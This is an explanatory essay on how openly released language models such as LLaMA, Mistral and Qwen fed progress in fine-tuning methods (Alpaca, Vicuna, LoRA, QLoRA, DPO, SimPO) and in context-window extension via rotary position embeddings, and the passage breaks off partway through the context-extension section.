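# How openly released language models contribute to algorithmic progress in training and agents

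## What is released with an open model and what counts as algorithmic progress

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, while developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through a website or programming interface.

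Open-weight models have become common research tools since February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA. Academics, companies and hobbyists have used them to look for cheaper ways of training and to build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. It is less clear how much of the resulting progress the releases caused, since some of it would have come anyway, inside companies or on other models. The answer depends partly on what a developer publishes and partly on what counts as progress.

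### How developers train a model, and what they can publish

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, divide a model into two main parts: the components that turn text into numbers, and the weights, a stack of matrices through which those numbers pass. The weights are useless before training. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text in batches, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's prediction of the next token. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In all later training, called post-training, developers have the model imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), show it pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and reward it for solving problems that a program can check (reinforcement learning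 with verifiable rewards). Users may also turn the finished model into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and memory and lets it take actions in a loop.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has documented all these stages for its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the following figures for a model with 32 billion parameters.

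| Stage | Training material | Time | Data published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of broad text, academic papers among it | about 44.5 days | the exact mix, and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and question answering, in each of two parallel runs | about 1.5 days | the mix, and a 2-trillion-token pool |
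| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day | the mix, and a 640-billion-token pool |
| Post-training | example answers, preference pairs, checkable problems | about 9 days | a dataset for each step |

Training took about 56 days in all on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers running the finished recipe once and excludes the experiments that produced it, so a group that starts from the published material saves more than the cost of the final run.

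With a model's weights, outsiders can run the model, fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with another or study its internals. To find out how training produced the model, they need the training code and data, which let them repeat the training or change one part of it and compare the results. Ettinger and colleagues also published small samples of their data, 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining, for groups with little compute.

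Intermediate checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Researchers can use them to see when a skill appears, or to restart training partway through with something changed. *OLMo* (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints of the institute's first model, one for every thousand training steps, citing a wish to reduce duplicated and often costly work. *SwaFlow* (2026) released 386 full training states, and other teams can resume training from any of them. It studied a different kind of language model and trained it on the pretraining data from Olmo 3, so it did not have to assemble a corpus.

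The last artefact is the technical report. It may have the widest reach, because a rival developer can read about a method and adopt it without using the weights, and closed developers read these reports too.

### Open weights and open source

People often call any model they can download "open source". People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) states that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

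Requiring information about the training data is weaker than requiring the data itself. In the questions and answers attached to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative reasons that training data do not correspond to source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use them when they modify a trained model. This is fair for modification but works less well for research, because researchers cannot check for leaked test questions with only a description of the dataset. If the test questions were in a model's pretraining data, an experimenter cannot tell whether a new training method taught the model anything. Ettinger and colleagues point out that with such contamination, a spurious reward can raise scores as much as a correct one.

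Few prominent releases meet even the Initiative's standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. Developers who publish everything call their models "fully open", but these models tend to be small, so researchers have to choose between a model whose history is known and one near the front of the field. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which defines full openness as being able to retrace every stage from released artefacts, describes a Swiss model with 8 billion, and the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) lists K3's weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure as published, but not its training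 data.

A model can be downloadable and still have a restrictive licence. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Moonshot's terms grew stricter between Kimi K2 and K3. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under a standard open-source software licence but limited commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. All of these count as open-weight models.

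### From GPT-2 to the Chinese model families

Developers ordinarily published their models' weights before withholding them became very profitable. OpenAI released GPT-1 with its weights in June 2018. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, citing the risk of spam and offensive output among other reasons, but released it nine months later. It has not released the weights of GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020.

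In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public and said it matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks. Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. The leak makes the effect of Meta's release harder to measure, because work that appeared that spring could have started from the approved copies or from those available without Meta's permission from early March.

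Later in 2023, Meta announced Llama 2 and published its weights the same day, so people did not have to rely on a leak. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks which models people built on from then. Through most of 2023, they usually started from the first two Llama generations or the early models of the French company Mistral. Llama 3 and 3.1 replaced these in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released that September, began to draw users away, and in December another Chinese company, DeepSeek, published its V3 model, followed soon after by the reasoning model R1. By late July 2025, Chinese models had passed American ones in cumulative downloads.

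According to RedMonk, the largest and best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, with rare exceptions such as Nemotron from Nvidia and Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and, by November, the weights of K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily Online. Some American companies had also changed their release policies. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed in 2026. Results about "open models" from 2023 are therefore mostly about Llama, while those from 2026 are more likely to be about Qwen or DeepSeek.

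### Measuring algorithmic progress

Models improve when developers use more compute, meaning more arithmetic during training, or when somebody finds a better method. Algorithmic progress is the improvement due to better methods, which give better performance from the same compute or the same performance from less.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for algorithmic progress, the compute-equivalent gain. For a technique that raises the score of a model trained with compute *C*, the gain is *C′*/*C*, where *C′* is the estimated training compute needed to reach the higher score without the technique. If an improved model trained with 10 units of compute does as well as an unimproved one trained with 50, the gain is 5. The same ratio works for techniques that save compute. An innovation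 that halves the compute needed for a given prediction error has a gain of 2, an example given in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

The unit allows different techniques to be compared, but it is somewhat unrealistic. A technique's gain depends on the test. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but found none on many other language tasks. The ratio also excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. One technique in their survey, in which a second model picks the best of a hundred candidate solutions, had a gain above 26 on a mathematics test but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. They based their estimates on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single one.

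The gain from a new method can also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function *f*(*C*). If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches it with *C*/*f*(*C*). When *f* is constant, a result from a small model carries over to a large one, but when *f* rises with *C*, a small experiment understates the method's value to a big developer. Gains are also harder to measure when developers publish little. The estimates in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cannot account for differences in training data between models, and developers often do not disclose detailed training information.

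There are two competing explanations for algorithmic progress. The first is that shared models drive it by letting many people experiment. Davidson and colleagues' survey gives a reason to believe this, because fine-tuning for the techniques it covered typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so someone who has the weights can often afford to try an idea. The second is that compute drives progress and open work mostly follows. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they could reconstruct to changes whose benefits grow with scale, and infer that progress has favoured developers with more compute. Mozilla's estimate that open models reach a given level on long tasks about four months after closed ones fits this view, although a lag in performance does not show who invented the methods. Each explanation could be right for a different stage of training, since the evidence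 for the first concerns post-training and the evidence for the second concerns pretraining.

### Three ways a finding can depend on a release

Whether a finding supports the first claim depends on what the release contributed to that finding. Using an open model in an experiment is weak evidence by itself, because researchers tend to use whatever models are available.

Some experiments are impossible without a release. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studies how models acquire language during training, and its evidence includes 27 checkpoints of the open model Pythia, from before the first training step to step 143,000. Nobody can recover those earlier states from the finished weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted researchers' uses of language models into eight categories. Five require the weights, including compressing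 and combining models. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly require them too, because closed developers offer only limited versions of either. CSET drew up this list from more than 250 papers that it had selected for their use of weights, so the list is a good guide to what weights permit but can't be used to estimate how often research needs them.

Other experiments would have been possible without released weights, but more expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) released the weights of 16 standard Transformer models, which anyone can download and test. For 48 runs of an alternative design, it could publish only the recipes and results, so a reader who wants those models has to train them again. The knowledge is available either way, but released weights save the expense of retraining.

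In the remaining cases, only the testing and spread of a finding relied on open models. Prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, is the only use on CSET's list that doesn't require weights. One prompting technique is to ask a model to reason step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at more than 9 on many benchmarks, without additional training. Researchers can discover a technique like this through a closed model's interface. Open models can then contribute a good deal to its adoption, because other people can check it on a fixed copy that the developer cannot alter or withdraw.

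Whether research would have been impossible without an open model or only more expensive depends on the researchers' budget. Most university groups cannot afford $2.75 million, but the amount is trivial for a leading company. It also depends on which other models were available. When LLaMA leaked, researchers could already download OPT, an earlier and weaker Meta model with up to 66 billion parameters, so a discovery made on LLaMA depended on that release only to the extent that OPT would not have been good enough.

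## Cheaper fine-tuning after the release of LLaMA

The LLaMA models were base models. Teaching them to follow instructions took a large set of example answers and enough memory to retrain billions of weights, and in early 2023 few groups outside the big companies had both. Over the following months, academics made both requirements much cheaper to meet. Some of their methods were developed directly from LLaMA, while others were older or would have worked on any open model.

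### Alpaca and Vicuna

On 13 March 2023, a Stanford group announced *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The group wrote that an academic lab needed a strong pretrained model and good training examples to build such a model. Meta had just supplied the pretrained model. To make the examples, the group used a closed model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and a simplified version of an earlier method called self-instruct. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted the OpenAI model with some of these to write more, until they had 52,000. This cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, at a cost of less than $100 on most cloud providers.

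The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. The group published its data and training recipe immediately but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. It barred commercial use because LLaMA's licence did so and OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its output to build competing models.

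*Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that in the three days before Alpaca appeared, hobbyists got a compressed copy of the same LLaMA model running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. On phones, the time per token fell from 26 seconds to one second within a day.

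Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a team from five universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The team adapted Alpaca's training code to conversations with several turns and raised the maximum length from 512 to 2,048 tokens. It cut the cost from about $1,000 to $300 by renting spare cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any moment.

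To test Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code. The team released Vicuna's code and weights but kept the training conversations private.

These prices exclude pretraining. By LMSYS's figures, Meta spent 82,000 chip-hours pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, about 3,400 times the 24 chip-hours that Alpaca's fine-tuning took. Both projects were cheap because Meta had already paid for nearly all of the computation and OpenAI's models had written the answers used for fine-tuning.

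### Low-rank adaptation

The Alpaca and Vicuna teams updated every weight in the model. That takes several times as much memory as running it, because the computer also has to store a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimiser's running averages. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft had already introduced a way around this in June 2021, called low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA* (2021). They guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself, so that far fewer numbers can describe it.

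1. Take a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, and keep it fixed.
2. Add two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*.
3. For an input *x*, compute *Wx* + *BAx* in place of *Wx*, with a constant that scales the second term.
4. Fill *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros, so that the model starts out unchanged. Then train only *A* and *B*.
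5. After training, add *BA* to *W* once and for all. The adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original.

The two thin matrices contain *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would adjust all of its entries, about 16.8 million. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many.

Hu and colleagues had access to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune it from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB, and shrank the file that stores each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. In a test of turning questions into database queries, a version with 4.7 million trained parameters scored 73.4%, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. It did slightly better than full fine-tuning at summarising conversations and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

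LoRA is the clearest evidence that cheap fine-tuning did not originate with LLaMA. It came out 20 months earlier, from a large company, Microsoft, that wanted to store and serve many customised copies of a closed model. Open models still contributed, because Microsoft also tested LoRA on RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, three smaller models with public weights, and released code and checkpoints for them so that outsiders could check the method without GPT-3. By July 2024, *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) described the literature on LoRA as growing exponentially.

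### QLoRA and Guanaco

LoRA reduces the extra memory that training needs, but the model's fixed weights still have to fit. At the usual 16 bits each, the weights of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA take up 130 GB, more than an A100 chip can hold. Existing methods for quantising a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, worked for running models but failed during training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, May 2023) combined quantisation with LoRA. It stored the fixed weights in 4 bits each and trained the LoRA matrices *A* and *B* in 16 bits. When the computer needs a fixed weight matrix for a multiplication, it converts that matrix back to 16 bits, and it passes the gradients through to *A* and *B*.

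They made this work with three additions:

- **4-bit NormalFloat.** Four bits can represent only 16 different values. The weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, so evenly spaced values would waste precision at the edges, where there are few weights. NormalFloat spaces the 16 values so that each one stands for about the same number of weights.
- **Double quantisation.** The program quantises weights in blocks of 64 and stores a 32-bit scaling constant for each block, which adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA quantises these constants too, which brings the overhead down to 0.127 bits and saves about 3 GB on the largest LLaMA.
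- **Paged optimisers.** When an unusually long example fills the graphics chip's memory, the system moves the optimiser's running averages to the computer's main memory and fetches them back when it needs them.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 GB of memory, about 12 bytes per parameter. QLoRA reduced this to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU, and made it possible to fine-tune the 33-billion-parameter version on a 24 GB consumer GPU.

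QLoRA hardly reduced the quality of the fine-tuned models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, LLaMA models of four sizes averaged 53.1% after QLoRA and 53.0% after 16-bit LoRA. With a standard 4-bit number format in place of NormalFloat, they averaged 52.2%. However, the main benchmark tests included full fine-tuning only for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters, because full fine-tuning at that size cost too much.

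The Washington group also corrected LoRA. The Microsoft team had added the thin matrices only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this did worse than full fine-tuning, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the Washington group added the matrices to every layer.

Because each run was cheap, the group could train more than 1,000 models and compare datasets systematically. Training on about 9,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of language tasks. But models trained on FLAN v2 did better on the MMLU benchmark. The group named its best chatbots Guanaco. The largest took 24 hours to train on one chip and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the 80-question Vicuna benchmark, plus or minus 4.4 percentage points.

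Dettmers and colleagues cautioned readers against relying too heavily on such scores. GPT-4, again the judge, gave higher scores to whichever answer came first in the prompt. It also rated its own answers much higher than human judges did, a difference equivalent to an extra 20 percentage points in its chance of winning a comparison. On a larger set of 953 prompts, it ranked ChatGPT slightly ahead of Guanaco.

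Later work has compressed models further. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the starting values of *A* and *B* to cancel as much of the quantisation error as possible, instead of starting from an unchanged quantised model. The benefit was largest at 2 bits per weight.

### The criticism that imitation copied style

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), a Berkeley paper released in the same month as QLoRA, disputed claims that a $300 model had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from ShareGPT. The results initially looked excellent, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

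Results were very different on tests with right and wrong answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Training on general imitation of ChatGPT made both models less accurate on facts but more like ChatGPT in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to be authoritative in tone before imitation training and 98% after. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge mistook this style for accuracy. More imitation data barely helped, whereas a bigger base model helped a lot, so Gudibande and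 colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models.

The QLoRA results support the same conclusion, even though Guanaco's training data came not from ChatGPT but from OpenAssistant, whose rules forbade contributors to use GPT models. A day of fine-tuning on good conversations turned the largest LLaMA into a popular chatbot without adding to its knowledge. The untuned model scored 63.4% on MMLU, and Guanaco scored 62.2%.

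The criticism has limits, some of which the Berkeley group acknowledged. Imitation can teach a narrow skill. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers closed more than half of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT (last column of the table). The group also tested only supervised fine-tuning, and suggested that the stronger model might be more useful for giving feedback on the weaker one's behaviour. This was hard for a small group to try in May 2023, because learning from feedback then meant using reinforcement learning.

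### Preference tuning without reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method at the time, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original. This last step usually uses an algorithm called PPO, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

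Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ for the same probability in the starting model. If the goal is to maximise a reward *r* minus β times a penalty for drifting away from π₀, the best possible model is known exactly:

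π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*,*y*) = β log [π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The standard statistical model of preferences assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share the same prompt, so the awkward *Z* term cancels. This leaves a loss that uses only the two language models. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, it is

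loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the number inside σ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) consists of repeating this over a fixed file of comparisons.

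The Stanford group tested DPO on three open models of at most 6 billion parameters, none of them LLaMA: GPT-2 for writing positive film reviews, GPT-J for summarising forum posts and Pythia for dialogue. In the summary test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting, and people who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The dialogue evidence is weaker because the only PPO-trained model the group could find did no better than untuned Pythia, which left them without a good PPO baseline.

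DPO became well known through Zephyr, a model released in October 2023 by a team at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by other models and scored by GPT-4. This required no human annotation, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of ten. Meta's Llama 2 Chat scored 6.86, although it was ten times the size and had learned from a large amount of human feedback.

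Zephyr was thus the experiment that the Berkeley group had suggested, and its results were mixed. Feedback from a stronger model improved on plain copying in chat tests. But Zephyr was still much worse than closed models at mathematics and code, and it scored 61% on MMLU against 70% for Llama 2 Chat. It beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, which scored 55%, but Tunstall and colleagues did not include the untuned Mistral 7B in that comparison, so it does not show whether the feedback added any knowledge. Later developers had more success distilling stronger models' worked reasoning along with their answers.

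The Zephyr team published code, data and models, and these became a test bench for new methods. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, followed the same pipeline with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They had noticed a flaw in DPO. It rewards a model for making the preferred answer more likely than it was in the reference model, but when the model writes, only its own probabilities matter. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO drops the reference model and compares those averages directly:

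loss = −log σ( (β/|*y*⁺|) log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − (β/|*y*⁻|) log π(*y*⁻|*x*) − γ )

The lengths |*y*⁺| and |*y*⁻| stop the model from favouring long answers, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO against eight other methods, using two versions of each model. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Their strongest model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for one version of GPT-4 Turbo. But it ranked only 25th on Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, up from 36th before the training. The training did improve the model, but the automatic benchmark greatly exaggerated its standing against other models, much as the Berkeley group had warned.

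*MDPO* (2025) extends SimPO to mathematical reasoning and describes it as one of the most popular preference-tuning methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that SimPO saves 70 to 140 GB of memory when training a 70-billion-parameter model by omitting the reference model, but warns that it can be less stable than DPO because nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

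### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

For four years after LoRA appeared, people disagreed about how much quality it gave up. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gave the most careful answer so far. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in every case. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ended at the same level. Three conditions limit this result:

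- When the dataset holds more information than the thin matrices can store, LoRA learns more slowly. Pretraining is far beyond this limit.
- LoRA has to cover all the layers, especially those outside attention that contain most of the parameters. Covering attention alone did worse even with the same number of trained weights.
- In some settings, LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning does when each update averages over many examples.

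In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter was enough to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explain this by the small amount of information in the training signal, since each attempt at a problem ends in a single reward that carries about one bit. One of their experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. This estimate applies to the simple family of algorithms they used and may not carry over to others.

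The researchers chose Llama for this experiment because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improved its mathematics, which would have made the result harder to interpret. They could make that choice only because the weights of several model families were public and Alibaba had described Qwen's training data.

Others could check the findings quickly. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation for its open training library, explains how to reproduce them. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports the same match on Qwen3 4B when data are limited. It also confirms that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning, a pattern Thinking Machines had no adequate theory to explain.

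The experiments also show that LoRA contributes little by the usual measure of algorithmic progress. Full fine-tuning of an *N* by *N* matrix takes about 3*N*² multiplications per token, and LoRA takes 2*N*² + 6*Nr*. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 67% of the arithmetic, or a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5 on the fine-tuning stage alone. The saving in memory is much larger, and a group without enough memory cannot run the experiment at all, so a measure based on compute leaves out most of the value that LoRA and QLoRA had for small groups.

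### What each method owed to open weights

| Method | Open models in the first tests | Part played by closed models | What open weights contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and Vicuna | LLaMA | Wrote the training answers | Saved the cost of pretraining |
| LoRA | RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2 | GPT-3 was the largest test | Testing and spread |
| QLoRA | LLaMA, T5, RoBERTa and others | GPT-4 judged the chatbots | Made the work possible |
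| DPO | GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia | GPT-4 judged the answers | Testing and spread |
| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | Wrote dialogues and scored answers | Saved the cost of pretraining |
| SimPO | Mistral 7B, Llama 3, Gemma 2 | GPT-4 judged the answers | Saved the cost of pretraining |

Some of these entries are debatable. A company with its own large model could have invented QLoRA, just as Microsoft invented LoRA. But a university group needed a model with released weights, because nobody can quantise a model or train through its weights using only an API. Dettmers and colleagues also tried NormalFloat on OPT, BLOOM and Pythia, and could have developed the method on any of them instead of Meta's LLaMA. Guanaco's scores, however, depended on how good LLaMA already was.

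DPO depended even less on any particular release. Its central step is algebraic, and the experiments ran on models that a well-funded lab could have trained itself. Open weights mattered more afterwards, when the Hugging Face team showed that DPO worked on a stronger model and Meng and colleagues used the same recipe to find its weakness. LoRA has a similar history. Microsoft's advice to adapt only the attention layers came from work that included GPT-3, which outsiders could not download. It took experiments on LLaMA, and later on Llama 3 and Qwen3, to show that the advice was wrong.

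## Extending how much text LLaMA could read

Meta trained LLaMA on passages of 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 English words, and the model performed badly on longer ones. The amount of text a model can process at once is its context window. Between June and August 2023, hobbyists, Meta and a small research group extended LLaMA's window to 32,768 tokens and Llama 2's to 131,072 by changing one formula several times. Most of them published each change within days and credited the previous one, so their contributions are unusually easy to trace.

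### Rotary position embeddings

An attention layer gives each token two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Multiplying one token's query by another's key (a dot product) gives a score that sets how much the first token draws on the second. This calculation doesn't account for word order, so the model needs a way to mark positions. LLaMA uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology published in 2021.

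RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair (*x*, *y*) as a point on a plane. If the token is at position *m*, RoPE rotates the point by the angle *m*θ:

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* cos *m*θ − *y* sin *m*θ, *x* sin *m*θ + *y* cos *m*θ)

Each pair turns at its own speed, θⱼ = 10,000^(−2*j*/*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and *j* numbers the pairs from 0. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, *d* is 128, so there are 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle about every 6 tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens. When the model multiplies a query at position *m* by a key at position *n*, their positions affect the result only through the distance *m* − *n*.

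RoPE does not work at every length, even though it uses only the distance between tokens. Researchers usually measure how well a model handles longer text with perplexity, where a value of 7 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely ones. On a collection of books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's perplexity rose from 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of context to more than 1,000 with 4,096.

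*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, explains LLaMA's failure on longer text by writing the attention score between two tokens as a function of the distance between them. The score is a sum of waves, one for each pair of vector dimensions. Training keeps the sum reasonable at distances up to 2,048 tokens but doesn't limit it beyond that. When the Meta team fitted such a sum to random values between −1 and 1 at distances within the trained range, it rose above 8,000 outside that range.

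*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem with longer text to the pairs that rotate slowly. The slowest pair turns by only about 14 degrees over 2,048 tokens, so longer text produces angles that never occurred in training.

Simply fine-tuning LLaMA on longer text barely extends how much it can read. When Chen and colleagues did this for more than 10,000 steps, the distance over which the model could retrieve information grew only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

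### Dividing every position by four

A hobbyist known as kaiokendev ran into the same problem in June 2023. Shifting the positions during training and picking them at random both failed. A talk by the researcher Ofir Press then suggested that models learn the particular positions in their training data rather than distance in general. To test this, kaiokendev restarted the count at zero after position 2,048, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA stayed coherent past 3,000 tokens. Giving four tokens in a row the same position worked even better. The final version was one line of code that multiplied every position by 1/4.

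Dividing every position by four can extend LLaMA's limit from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. Position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and position 5,001 becomes 1,250.25. Every position then falls inside the trained range, although most fall between the whole numbers that the model was trained on. Neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart, so the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 14 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57. The model needs some fine-tuning to adjust to this finer spacing.

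kaiokendev used the method in SuperHOT, a LoRA adapter with an 8,192-token window, and judged the results mainly by reading what the models wrote. Other hobbyists soon published 8,000-token versions of Vicuna, Guanaco and about a dozen other LLaMA derivatives.

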